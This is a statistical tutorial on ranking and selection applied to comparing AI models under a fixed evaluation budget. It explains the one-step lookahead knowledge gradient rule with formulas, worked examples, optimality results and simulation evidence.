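# One-step lookahead allocation for comparing AI models under a fixed evaluation budget

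## What is ranking and selection, and how does a model comparison fit it?

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that studies how to find the best of several alternatives when their performance can't be observed directly. Each alternative has a fixed but unknown true mean performance, which an experimenter can learn about only through samples, noisy measurements scattered around that mean. Samples require money or time, so the experimenter can collect only a limited number before naming one alternative as the best. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, write that a selection procedure determines how many samples each alternative receives and then which alternative to pick.

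Statisticians first used ranking and selection to compare grain varieties and drug treatments. Engineers later applied it to simulated factories and inventory systems. A company choosing a language model for its help desk faces the same kind of problem. It has several candidate models and a set of test questions, but it can pay for only a limited number of scored answers.

### A model evaluation in the terms of the field

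| Ranking and selection | Model evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | An AI model, with its prompt and tools where these are part of what the test covers | Eight candidates for a help desk |
| Conditions of one measurement (a plot of land, a patient, a simulated day) | Item: one test question or task | One past customer question |
| Sample | One score of one model on one item | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
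| True mean | The model's average score over all the items that matter | 0.74 |
| Budget | The number of samples, or the money, fixed before the evaluation starts | 4,000 scored answers |
| Allocation policy | A rule that turns the scores so far into the next model to sample | 500 answers from each model |
| Final choice | The model with the highest estimated mean | The model the company deploys |

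Several groups formulated model evaluation this way in 2026. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) does so for machine translation, where paid human annotators score the output. The allocation policy chooses only the model, which then receives the first item in a queue that it has not yet answered. This separates the choice of model from the choice of item, which a different body of research covers.

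*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) represents a model comparison as a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. A model's true mean is the average of its row. The evaluator can afford to uncover only a limited number of cells and wants the highest chance of naming the best row. The paper reports that uncovering every cell can cost up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks.

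An alternative can be a particular configuration of a model. In *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each alternative as a combination of a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), safety guardrails and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Five prompts, three sets of guardrails and four temperatures make sixty alternatives, all using the same model. Hu and colleagues, who come from ranking and selection, view the language model as a noisy simulator that they can query but not look inside.

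These papers define the true mean differently. For Tolochinsky and colleagues, it is the average over a fixed benchmark, so an evaluator who uncovered a whole row of their table would know it exactly. Hu and colleagues draw tasks from an unknown distribution, such as the queries customers will send, so an evaluator can only estimate the mean from a finite test.

### Noise, prior and posterior

Variance measures how widely samples scatter and is the average squared distance between a sample and the true mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the score. If a model answers 70% of items correctly and each item is scored 1 or 0, the scores have a mean of 0.7, a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.46. The mean of *n* independent samples has 1/*n* of the variance of a single sample, so with 100 samples the standard deviation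 of the mean is about 0.046. Halving that takes 400 samples.

Bayesian statistics describes what an evaluator believes about a true mean with a probability distribution. The distribution before any sample is the prior, and the distribution after some samples is the posterior. The usual choice for both is the normal distribution, the bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Suppose the prior has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and each sample has a known variance σ². Define n₀ = σ²/σ₀². After *n* samples with average x̄, the posterior is again normal, with

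posterior mean = (n₀μ₀ + n·x̄) / (n₀ + n)

posterior variance = σ² / (n₀ + n)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed average of n samples. The prior counts as much as n₀ samples, and *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) calls n₀ + n the effective sample size.

Suppose an evaluator's prior for a new model's mean score has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and single-item scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior then has the same weight as n₀ = 0.25/0.01 = 25 items. If the model averages 0.72 on 75 items, the posterior mean is (25 × 0.60 + 75 × 0.72)/100 = 0.69. The posterior variance is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05.

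The same rule works one sample at a time. If the effective sample size is N and the current posterior mean is m, a new score y moves the mean to m + (y − m)/(N + 1). In the example, a correct answer would raise the mean from 0.69 to about 0.693, and a wrong one would lower it to about 0.683. The new posterior variance, σ²/(N + 1), is the same whatever the score. So before taking a sample, the evaluator can calculate how much more certain she will be afterwards and how far her estimate is likely to move, a calculation that all one-step lookahead rules depend on.

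### Two ways to be right

The quality of the final choice can be measured in two ways. The probability of correct selection is the chance that the chosen model is truly the best. The opportunity cost is the true mean of the best model minus the true mean of the chosen one. Its average over many repetitions is the expected opportunity cost, which the machine-learning literature calls simple regret. As *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) points out, the expected opportunity cost reflects both the chance of a wrong choice and its consequence, whereas the probability of correct selection treats all wrong choices the same.

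The probability of correct selection and the expected opportunity cost can rank allocation policies in opposite orders. Suppose three models have true means of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60. Policy P selects the best model in 55 runs out of 100 and the 0.79 model in the other 45. Policy Q selects the best model in 90 runs and the 0.60 model in the other 10. Q has the higher probability of correct selection, 0.90 against 0.55, but its expected opportunity cost is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, more than four times P's 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045.

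A contest organiser, who has to announce a winner, has reason to prefer Q. A company that will run the chosen model for a year would probably prefer P, because a one-point shortfall is hard to notice, unlike a twenty-point one. The probability of good selection is a compromise between the two measures. It is the chance of choosing a model within some tolerance δ of the best. With δ = 0.02, P makes a good selection every time.

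The evaluator's goal also affects which model she finally picks. If she wants a low expected opportunity cost, she picks the model with the highest posterior mean. That model is usually also the most likely to be the best, but it may not be if she has sampled some models much more than others. The knowledge gradient, the one-step rule in this report, is designed to reduce expected opportunity cost.

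### From equal to sequential allocation

Ranking and selection began with a complaint about hypothesis tests. In the 1940s, a researcher with several varieties of grain would test whether they all had the same mean yield. Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, trace the complaint to Edward Paulson, who objected in 1949 that such a test gives no guidance once it rejects equality. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer replaced the test with a procedure for ranking the means, which had the first provable guarantee of a correct selection.

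Bechhofer's procedure uses equal allocation. Every alternative receives the same number of samples, and the one with the highest average wins. The experimenter names an error rate α and a gap δ, the smallest difference in means worth detecting. The number of samples per alternative is then

n = 2h²σ²/δ², rounded up,

where h is a constant that grows with the number of alternatives and with the confidence required. For two models, 95% confidence and a standard deviation of 0.5, h is about 1.645. A gap of 0.05 then calls for 542 samples per model, and a gap of 0.02 calls for 3,382. The formula guards against the worst case, in which every other alternative lies exactly δ below the best.

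With two-stage allocation, the experimenter doesn't need to know the variance in advance. In Yosef Rinott's 1978 procedure, a small first stage estimates each alternative's variance, and the second stage gives more samples to the noisier alternatives. In *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, Nelson (2022) applied the procedure to four designs for a failure-resistant system, with 50 first-stage samples each. The final sample counts were 809, 625, 769 and 1,244. The design with 769 samples had the lowest average, about 1,400 time units below the highest, which was 9,755. Its low average did not reduce its sample count, because Rinott's formula uses the variances but not the means.

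Fully sequential allocation uses the means as well. After every sample, the experimenter updates her estimates and decides where the next sample goes. Nelson's example uses a budget of 500 samples to compare five plans for assigning resources to a project. Each plan received 20 samples at the start, and a sequential rule allocated the remaining 400 one by one. The plans ended with 63, 20, 91, 190 and 136 samples. One plan received none after its first 20, and the winning plan received the most.

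Nelson's project example has a fixed budget, where the experimenter sets the number of samples in advance and tries to choose as well as possible with them. Bechhofer and Rinott worked with fixed confidence, also called fixed precision, where the experimenter sets the acceptable chance of error and tries to reach it with few samples. Fixed-confidence procedures can also be sequential. Nelson ran Paulson's 1964 elimination procedure on eleven alternatives whose true means rose from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Each round took one sample from every remaining alternative. The procedure eliminated the first alternative after 422 rounds and the runner-up in round 2,035. It used 11,064 samples in total, about half of the 22,385 that sampling all eleven in every round would have taken.

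Chick et al. argue that these two settings leave out a third, in which the experimenter fixes neither number and minimises the cost of sampling plus the expected opportunity cost. This requires measuring the loss from a wrong choice in the same units as the cost of sampling. Tolochinsky et al. and Zouhar et al. work with a fixed budget, as do most evaluators who have a sum of money and a deadline. A fixed budget also simplifies the problem, because sampling stops when the money is gone and the model with the best estimate is selected, so only the allocation is left to decide.

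### Simulation, Bayesian methods and bandits

Field trials and clinical trials run in batches, which suited procedures with one or two stages. Computer simulations produce samples one after another, which encouraged sequential methods from the 1990s. Richard Conway had already recommended ranking and selection for simulation in 1963, but according to Fu and Henderson, the early procedures could handle only about ten alternatives within a reasonable budget.

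A Bayesian approach developed in parallel, going back at least to Irwin Bross in 1950. In this approach, the value of a sample is how much its information would improve the final decision. Stephen Chick and Koichiro Inoue built allocation procedures on this idea in 2001, and Peter Frazier and colleagues developed the knowledge gradient in a 2008 paper. A related method, optimal computing budget allocation, dates from Chun-Hung Chen's 1994 doctoral thesis and divides the budget to make a correct selection likely.

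In principle, the ideal way to allocate a fixed budget is to work backwards from the last sample to the first, finding the best action in every state of belief that could arise. Hardly anyone does this because, as Hong and colleagues explain, the calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of stages grows. Practical procedures approximate it. The knowledge gradient makes the most drastic simplification, treating the next sample as if it were the last and taking the one with the greatest expected benefit. Researchers call such a rule myopic.

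Computer scientists arrived at the same selection problem through the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler facing several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In the classic bandit problem, the payout from every pull counts. In the variant called best-arm identification, only the gambler's final choice of arm counts, as in ranking and selection. Work on best-arm identification usually assumes that samples are bounded or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, while ranking and selection usually assumes that samples are normally distributed. Fu and Henderson found little exchange between the two communities, although both descend from Bechhofer's paper. Research on AI evaluation now draws on both. Zouhar and colleagues and Tolochinsky and colleagues start from bandits, while Hu and colleagues start from ranking and selection.

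### What the standard theory assumes

The knowledge gradient in its simplest form rests on five assumptions.

- Samples are independent. The error in one score carries no information about the error in any other, whether the scores belong to the same model or to different ones.
- The noise is normal, so that scores scatter around the true mean in a bell curve.
- The evaluator knows the variance of a single score before she starts. The simplest version also gives every model the same variance.
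- Every sample costs the same, which makes the budget a plain count.
- There is one choice, at the end. Nothing that happens during the evaluation matters except through its effect on which model the evaluator finally selects.

When all five hold, the rule has an exact formula that takes a few lines of code. But in an evaluation of AI models, scores are often just right or wrong, all the models may be tested on the same items, and prices vary from one model to the next. Can a rule that looks only one sample ahead still choose well which model to test next?

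## How does the one-step rule choose which model to test next?

In a sequential design, the evaluator uses an allocation policy to choose each new sample based on the scores so far. To define the best possible policy, statisticians write the evaluation as a dynamic program, a multi-stage decision problem in which each decision changes the situation the evaluator faces at the next stage.

### The evaluation as a dynamic program

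Suppose an evaluator has k models and a budget of T samples, and every score has the same known variance σ². The dynamic program then has four parts.

- The state is what the evaluator believes at a given moment. For each model x it holds the posterior mean m_x and the precision, which is one divided by the posterior variance. The posterior variance is σ²/n_x, where n_x is the model's effective sample size, so storing n_x is as good as storing the precision. These 2k numbers summarise all the scores so far, whatever order they came in.
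- The action is the choice of which model to sample.
- The transition is Bayes' rule. The sampled model's n_x goes up by one and its posterior mean moves by a random amount. The other models' numbers stay as they were.
- The reward comes only at the end, and equals the highest posterior mean in the final state.

Maximising this reward minimises expected opportunity cost, because the chosen model's final posterior mean is its expected true mean, and the best model's true mean doesn't depend on which models the evaluator samples.

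Hong and colleagues put all fixed-budget selection problems in this form, with one or more samples per stage. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan, 2025) does the same for prompts. The alternatives are different wordings of an instruction to a language model, one measurement is a prompt's accuracy on a validation set of up to 100 examples, and the budget is 30 measurements. The paper uses the knowledge gradient to choose which prompt to test next.

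People who work on Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, call a rule for choosing the next test an acquisition function. Powell prefers "policy" in *The Knowledge Gradient* because he regards these learning problems as ordinary sequential decision problems.

### Why evaluators can't compute the best policy

Let V_t(S) be the expected final reward from state S after t samples, if the evaluator makes every remaining choice perfectly. Then

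V_T(S) = the largest m_x in S

V_t(S) = the largest value, over all models x, of E[V_{t+1}(S′) | S, x]

where S′ is the state after one more sample of x. The second line is Bellman's equation. It defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, so a computer can start at the last sample and work backwards. The best policy then picks, in every state, the model that attains the largest value.

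There are too many states to tabulate. In the help desk example, with eight candidates and 4,000 scored answers, suppose we store each posterior mean to the nearest hundredth, which allows about 100 values. The eight means then have 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ possible combinations, and there are about 1.6 × 10²⁴ ways to divide up to 4,000 samples among the eight models. The full table would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries, each requiring eight integrals.

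Three models and 1,000 samples still give about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ entries. A grid of hundredths is also too coarse, because after 100 items a single score typically moves a mean by less than 0.005. Frazier (2012) explains in *Tutorial* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

Exact solutions exist for some neighbouring problems. Frazier cites work that solves the problem of comparing one unknown alternative with another of known value, with a charge for each sample instead of a fixed budget. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies a related idea to sets of language-model configurations. The evaluator pays for each batch of items, and her reward is the chosen configuration's score minus her total spending. She may choose only a configuration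 she has tested on the entire benchmark.

Under those terms, the problem splits into one small dynamic program per configuration. Each program computes the configuration's Gittins index, which is the lowest guaranteed score that would make her stop testing that configuration. The best policy tests the unfinished configuration with the highest index and stops when a finished one has the highest index.

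This separation does not hold under a fixed budget, because a sample used on one model is no longer available for the others. Xie and colleagues' proof also does not cover the case where the evaluator may choose a partly tested configuration, which is nearly always allowed in practice. So an evaluator with a fixed budget has to approximate.

One option is to replace the exact value function with a simpler one, as Peng, Chong and colleagues (2017) do in *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control*. Another is to divide the samples in advance, without adapting to results as they arrive. *Important Allocation Rules* calls the best such division the *best fixed allocation*. The myopic rule still adapts to new results but plans only one step ahead.

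### Splitting the final reward into one-step gains

Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik gave this shortcut a precise place in the dynamic program in their 2008 paper. Let V(S), without a subscript, be the highest posterior mean in state S. It is the score that the evaluator could expect from her choice if she stopped there. If S_0 is the state before the first sample and S_T the state after the last, then

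V(S_T) = V(S_0) + [V(S_1) − V(S_0)] + [V(S_2) − V(S_1)] + … + [V(S_T) − V(S_{T−1})]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any sequence of samples. It turns a single reward at the end into T smaller ones, one for each sample. The knowledge gradient of model x is the expected size of the next bracket if the next sample goes to x:

KG(x) = E[V(S_{t+1}) | S_t, x] − V(S_t)

The policy samples the model with the largest KG(x).

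The only approximation so far is in the last step, where the knowledge gradient maximises each bracket by itself. A sample of x also changes the state from which all the later gains will come, and an optimal policy would take that into account. When only one sample remains, there are no later brackets, so the rule agrees with Bellman's equation.

The bracketed term can be negative for an individual score, for example when the leading model scores badly and its posterior mean drops. But the term's expected value can't be negative, as Wang and colleagues note. The evaluator could always ignore the new score and keep her current choice, whose expected true mean is the same as before, so choosing after she sees the score does at least as well on average.

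### The formula

To calculate KG(x), the evaluator needs to know how far the posterior mean of x is likely to move and how far it would have to move to change her choice.

Before the next score arrives, the expected movement is zero. If she expected the mean to rise, her current estimate would be too low. The variance of the movement equals the amount by which the posterior variance will fall, because her present uncertainty consists of the part that the new score will resolve and the part that will remain. That amount is σ²/n_x − σ²/(n_x + 1), which simplifies to σ²/(n_x(n_x + 1)). The standard deviation of the coming change is therefore

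s_x = σ / √(n_x(n_x + 1))

The new posterior mean is m_x + s_x·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). Xie and colleagues use the same random walk for their configurations, but with a batch of items instead of a single item.

Now let d_x be the gap between m_x and the highest posterior mean among the other models, taken as a positive number. If x is behind, a new score is useful only when it lifts x past the leader, and the gain is then s_x·Z − d_x. If x is ahead, the score is useful only when it drops x below the runner-up, because the evaluator then switches and avoids a worse choice. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both cases have the same expected gain:

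KG(x) = s_x · f(z_x), with z_x = −d_x / s_x and f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. Φ(z_x) is the probability that the next score of x changes which model leads.

The function f falls steeply as z becomes more negative, from about 0.40 at z = 0 to 0.083 at −1, 0.0085 at −2 and 0.000007 at −4. A model therefore has a high knowledge gradient if its estimate is still uncertain and its posterior mean is close to the highest.

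Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke derived the formula in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996), for independent normal alternatives with a common known variance and a loss proportional to the shortfall in the mean. According to Frazier, they also introduced its repeated use, one sample at a time, as the (R1, …, R1) policy. The 2008 paper analysed the same policy as a dynamic program and called it the knowledge gradient.

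### The algorithm

1. Give every model a prior. An evaluator with no earlier information can test each model on a few items first, then use the average as its posterior mean and the number of items as n_x. Frazier gives ten samples per alternative as a common choice.
2. Find the highest and second-highest posterior means. The leader's gap is the distance between the two. Every other model's gap is its distance from the leader.
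3. For each model, calculate s_x, then z_x, then s_x · f(z_x).
4. Test the model with the largest value on its next unanswered item.
5. Update that model alone. Its posterior mean becomes m_x + (y − m_x)/(n_x + 1), where y is the new score, and its n_x goes up by one.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget is gone, then choose the model with the highest posterior mean.

Straightforward code can fail at step 3 because the values can be too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent. For example, if two models are two percentage points apart after 1,000 items each and σ is 0.45, then z is about −44, and φ(z) is so small that the program returns a value of zero for both models. If every other model's value is also zero, the program has no basis for choosing one. Calculating the logarithm of each value, without calculating the value itself first, and comparing the logarithms avoids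 the problem.

### A worked example

An evaluator is comparing models A, B and C. A has averaged 0.72 on 100 items, B 0.70 on 50, and C 0.60 on 25. The standard deviation of a single score is 0.45. She started with a flat prior, which carries no information, so each model's posterior mean is its average score and n_x is the number of items model x has been tested on.

| Model | m_x | n_x | s_x | Gap d_x | z_x | f(z_x) | Value of one sample |
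|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 100 | 0.00448 | 0.02 | −4.47 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| B | 0.70 | 50 | 0.00891 | 0.02 | −2.24 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 0.60 | 25 | 0.01765 | 0.12 | −6.80 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

For B, the standard deviation of the coming change is 0.45/√(50 × 51) = 0.00891. The gap to A is 0.02, so z = −0.02/0.00891 = −2.24. At this z, φ is 0.0321 and Φ is 0.0124, so f(z) = −2.24 × 0.0124 + 0.0321, or about 0.0043. Multiplying by 0.00891 gives 0.000038.

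B has the largest value, so the evaluator tests B next. A simpler rule, which Wang and colleagues call the greedy policy, always tests the current leader and would select A. Another simpler rule tests the model with the most uncertain mean. It would select C, whose posterior standard deviation is 0.09, compared with 0.064 for B and 0.045 for A. But C is so far behind that its next score has only about a five-in-a-trillion chance of putting it in the lead.

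A and B have the same gap, since each is the other's closest rival, and they differ only in s_x. B has been tested on half as many items, so one more score moves its mean about twice as far. Because f is steep, that factor of two makes a sample of B worth about 10,000 times as much as a sample of A.

The value is in the same units as the score, so a value of 0.0038 percentage points means that one more answer from B should raise the true mean score of the model finally chosen by that much on average. B has a 1.2% chance of taking the lead, and the mean gain when it does is about 0.3 percentage points. To take the lead, B would need to score above 1.72 on its next item. The normal model allows such a score, although no right-or-wrong item can produce it.

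If B answers the next item correctly, its mean rises to 0.706 and the value of sampling it again rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If B answers incorrectly, its mean falls to 0.686 and the value drops to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is still far more than the value of sampling A or C, so the rule samples B again in either case.

The evaluator eventually tests C again. If the three averages stayed exactly where they are, she would give B another 50 items to match the number A has had, and then alternate between the two. Once both had reached 147 items, a sample of either would be worth slightly less than a sample of C, so she would test C next. In practice the averages change as results come in, so the order would differ from run to run.

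### Tuning and computing cost

Many alternatives to the knowledge gradient have a parameter that the user must set. For example, an upper confidence bound policy tests the model with the highest sum of estimated mean and uncertainty bonus, and the user must decide how large to make the bonus. Powell, who supervised the original work on the knowledge gradient, considers this tuning hard and widely overlooked. He writes that lookahead policies take more computing but generally have nothing to tune.

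He is partly right, since the formula contains only means, counts and σ. But the evaluator has to supply σ and either a prior or a number of starting items. These are assumptions about the models, and she can get them wrong. For example, after ten items with σ = 0.45, the standard deviation of a model's mean is still 0.14, so a good model can easily start out well behind. Powell recommends the rule mainly where experiments are expensive and prior knowledge is worth using.

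The rule requires little computation. For each sample, it finds the two highest means in one pass through the list, then evaluates f once per model, so the work per sample grows in proportion to the number of models. Eight models and 4,000 samples require 32,000 evaluations of f, which an ordinary laptop finishes in well under a second.

The rule needs this little computation because it treats the models' means as unrelated, so a score for one model doesn't change the estimates for the others. Wang and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their prompts combine five features, such as a tone and a set of worked examples, in 27,360 possible ways, and a score for one prompt changes the estimates for all the prompts that share a feature with it. To avoid checking every prompt, the researchers approximate the expected gain at a few chosen points and use an optimisation program to search for the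 best prompt at each step.

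## When is testing one step at a time optimal, and how far can it fall short?

The knowledge gradient ignores how many samples remain, so given the same posterior means and sample counts, it makes the same choice with 4,000 answers left as with one. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik showed in their 2008 paper that this causes no loss in some cases, and they bounded the loss in the rest. Loss here means extra expected opportunity cost, and their proofs assume independent normal samples with a common known variance.

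### One sample left, or no limit on samples

The knowledge gradient is optimal by construction when one sample is left. It is also consistent, meaning that it is certain to find the best model if the budget grows without limit. Suppose that it stopped testing some model x after finitely many samples. Then s_x, the standard deviation of the change that one more score would bring to x's posterior mean, would stay at a fixed positive value. The gap between x and the leader would settle at some finite size, so x's knowledge gradient, KG(x), would stay above some positive number. For every model that the rule kept testing, this standard deviation and the knowledge gradient would shrink towards zero. Eventually KG(x) would be the largest and the rule would test x again, which contradicts the assumption. So every model receives unlimited samples, and every posterior mean converges to the true mean.

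Consistency is a weak guarantee, since even equal allocation, which ignores the scores, is consistent, and a consistent policy need not be rate-optimal. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, add that the knowledge gradient is the only stationary policy that is optimal both for a single sample and in the limit. A stationary policy chooses based on current beliefs, regardless of how many samples are left. The result is a weaker recommendation than it may seem, because it follows almost entirely from this definition. To be optimal when one sample is left, a stationary policy must always choose as the knowledge gradient does.

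### Two models

For two models, the knowledge gradient is optimal at any budget. Their gaps are equal, so the posterior means do not affect the choice, and the rule picks the model with the larger s_x. When both models have the same variance, this is the one with the smaller effective sample size.

The proof uses persistence, which means that if the rule selects B but the evaluator tests A, the rule still selects B afterwards, whatever A scored. This holds for two models because testing A only makes A better known, which leaves B even further behind in sample size.

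Now suppose the rule is optimal whenever N − 1 samples remain, and consider an evaluator with N samples who tests A first when the rule selects B. By persistence, the rule still selects B next, and by assumption that choice is optimal. So the best plan that starts with A continues with B. If she starts with B instead, she can get the same two samples by testing A next, and she may have a better option. Starting with B is therefore at least as good. Since the rule is optimal with one sample left, it follows by induction that it is optimal for any budget.

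In a head-to-head comparison from equal priors, the optimal policy is to alternate between the two models. An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 answers can assign 500 to each model before seeing any scores, and no adaptive rule will do better on average. If she already knows one model well, the optimal policy is to test the other until their effective sample sizes match, then alternate. For example, if the model in use has an effective sample size of 400 and its proposed replacement has 25, the replacement gets the first 375 answers. After alternation, the replacement has received 688 answers in total and the model in use 312.

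This remains true even if the replacement is doing badly, because under a fixed budget the only other use for the next answer is to learn more about the model the evaluator already knows better. If she were allowed to stop early, she might be right to think, after 300 poor answers, that testing the replacement further would waste money.

An uneven split moderately increases the expected opportunity cost. Suppose two models have equal prior means, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.45, with 100 answers to share between them. The expected opportunity cost is 0.0088 with a 50–50 split and 0.0110, a quarter more, with an 80–20 split.

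### Several models without noise

In the other exact result, the knowledge gradient is optimal for any number of models and every budget if two conditions hold. Samples must have no noise, so that one sample reveals a model's true mean, and models with higher prior means must have prior variances at least as high as those of models with lower prior means.

Noise-free samples can occur in practice. If the true mean is the average over a fixed benchmark, as it is for Tolochinsky and colleagues, a complete run gives it exactly. Suppose an evaluator has eight candidates and the budget for complete runs of three. The ordering condition holds if the candidates she expects most from are also those she knows least about, which may well be the case for newly released models. She should then run the three most promising candidates, in order.

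The proof again relies on persistence. Among the untested models, the one with the highest prior mean is closest to the current best score and is also the most uncertain, so its knowledge gradient is the largest. Testing another model can raise the best score, but it can't change which untested model is closest to that score or which is the most uncertain.

Without the ordering condition, a single result can reverse the rule's ranking of two models. Suppose the best model so far is known to score 0.70. The evaluator expects 0.69 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.60 from C, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A complete run of B is worth 0.0115 and a run of C 0.0083, so the rule ranks B first. If she runs a fourth model, D, and it scores 0.80, B would have to beat her expectation by 2.75 standard deviations to take the lead, and C by only two. The value of running B falls to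 0.00004 and that of C to 0.00085, so the rule now ranks C first. The order-swapping argument then fails, so it can't rule out a loss from following the rule, though there may be none in this example.

In both of these special cases, the evaluator can work out the whole optimal sequence before seeing any scores. With two models, the sequence depends only on sample counts, and without noise, it tests models in order of prior mean, starting with the highest. The theorems that hold for every budget therefore apply to cases where adapting to the scores has no value. For three or more models with noisy scores, where a sequential rule might help, the 2008 paper gives a bound on the loss.

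### The 2008 bound

The bound comes from the formula s_x · f(z_x). Since z_x is never positive, f is at most f(0) = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. And s_x can only shrink as samples of x accumulate. So if

c = (largest s_x at the start) / √(2π)

then no sample taken at any point, under any policy, has an expected gain above c.

Over N samples, the knowledge gradient falls short of the best possible policy by at most c(N − 1). On the first sample, it gains at least as much as the best policy because it maximises the gain from that sample. On each of the other N − 1 samples, the best policy gains at most c and the knowledge gradient gains at least zero, so the shortfall is at most c per sample.

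For a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.45, the prior counts as much as n₀ = 0.2025/0.01 = 20.25 answers. Then s_x = 0.45/√(20.25 × 21.25) = 0.0217, and c = 0.00865. With N = 1,000, the bound is 999 × 0.00865 ≈ 8.6, although scores only range from 0 to 1.

If eight models share that prior, the highest of their true means should exceed the common prior mean by about 0.142 on average. No policy can gain more than that, even with perfect knowledge of every model, so the knowledge gradient can't fall short of the best policy by more than 0.142. The theorem's bound, c(N − 1), passes 0.142 at the eighteenth sample and is looser than this simpler bound from then on, because it treats every later sample as if it were worth as much as the first one between two tied models.

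### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Wang and Powell looked for a bound that doesn't grow with the budget. They treated the knowledge gradient as a greedy algorithm, which builds a collection by always adding whatever helps most at the moment. Greedy algorithms have a well-known guarantee when the collection's value is submodular. This means it has diminishing returns, so an addition never helps a larger collection more than it would help a smaller one contained in it. Here the collection consists of samples and can include many from the same model.

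When returns diminish, the greedy rule is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose the best policy with N samples gains G in total and the greedy rule has gained g so far. Adding all N of the best policy's samples would close the gap G − g, and under diminishing returns they can add at most N times what the best single sample adds now. The greedy rule takes that best single sample, so its next step closes at least 1/N of the gap. After N steps, at most (1 − 1/N)^N of the original gap remains. This fraction is 35% for N = 10 and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as N grows.

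The condition this guarantee requires does not hold, and even if it did, the guarantee would be weak for a model comparison. If the best policy would improve the expected score of the chosen model by ten points, the knowledge gradient could fall short of that by as much as 3.7 points and still meet the guarantee.

For a policy that adapts to results, diminishing returns has to hold however the scores turn out, meaning that the expected gain from one more sample of a model must never rise. Wang and Powell prove that this condition fails for every independent normal prior when the samples are noisy. Their counterexample is a common situation in which the runner-up does a little better than expected, which narrows the gap and makes one more sample of the leader more useful than before.

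In the worked example, model A led model B by 0.72 to 0.70, and one more answer from A was worth 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. If B gets its next item right, B's mean rises to 0.706. An answer from A is then worth about 10⁻⁶, more than 250 times as much, even though there is no new data on A.

Wang and Powell therefore use a weaker condition. They fix in advance how many samples each model receives, average the value of that allocation over all possible scores, and require these averages to show diminishing returns. The 63% guarantee then holds again, but for a different quantity, which they call the prior-value of a policy. To compute it, they take each allocation the policy might end up with, average its value over all possible scores, weight that average by the allocation's probability, and add up the results.

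The prior-value leaves out the benefit of adapting to scores. A good policy gives B 300 samples in the runs where B's scores make those samples useful, but the prior-value counts them as if they came in a typical run. Since the prior-value is a weighted average over fixed allocations, no policy's prior-value can exceed that of the best fixed allocation. The theorem therefore compares the knowledge gradient only with a division of the budget made in advance, and the measure it uses excludes any benefit from responding to scores.

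Even the weaker condition is hard to establish. Wang and Powell prove it for two models with equal prior means, where the knowledge gradient is already known to be optimal. For two models with different prior means, they show that the condition on how their samples interact holds once both models have enough samples. For three or more models, there is no closed formula, and they suggest checking numerically.

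The condition can fail for a single model too. Suppose a rival's score is known exactly, and a new model has a prior mean ten points lower, with the same prior and noise as before. The first ten answers from the new model raise the expected score of the final choice by 0.10 percentage points. The second ten add 0.15, the third ten 0.11 and the fourth ten 0.08. Returns rise before they fall because a handful of noisy answers can hardly overturn a ten-point deficit, whereas twenty sometimes can. The total value therefore follows an S-curve as the number of answers grows. Wang and Powell stress that this shape comes from the learning problem, not the policy. But it particularly hurts a one-step rule, which counts only the small gain from the first step and ignores the larger gains that follow.

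### What simulations found

The theory leaves the practical cases open, so most of the evidence about them comes from simulation. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik generated 100 random selection problems with between 2 and 100 alternatives and a budget of 1, 3 or 10 samples per alternative. They ran each policy 100,000 times on each problem, enough to detect small differences in average results. The knowledge gradient performed about as well as the competing policies or clearly better.

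Those budgets are small for model evaluation, since the help desk evaluator has 500 answers per model. The simulated samples also came from the same normal model with known variance that was used to derive the rule's formula. The result is good evidence that the rule allocates the first few samples sensibly, when priors still matter, but weak evidence about how well it allocates the five-hundredth sample.

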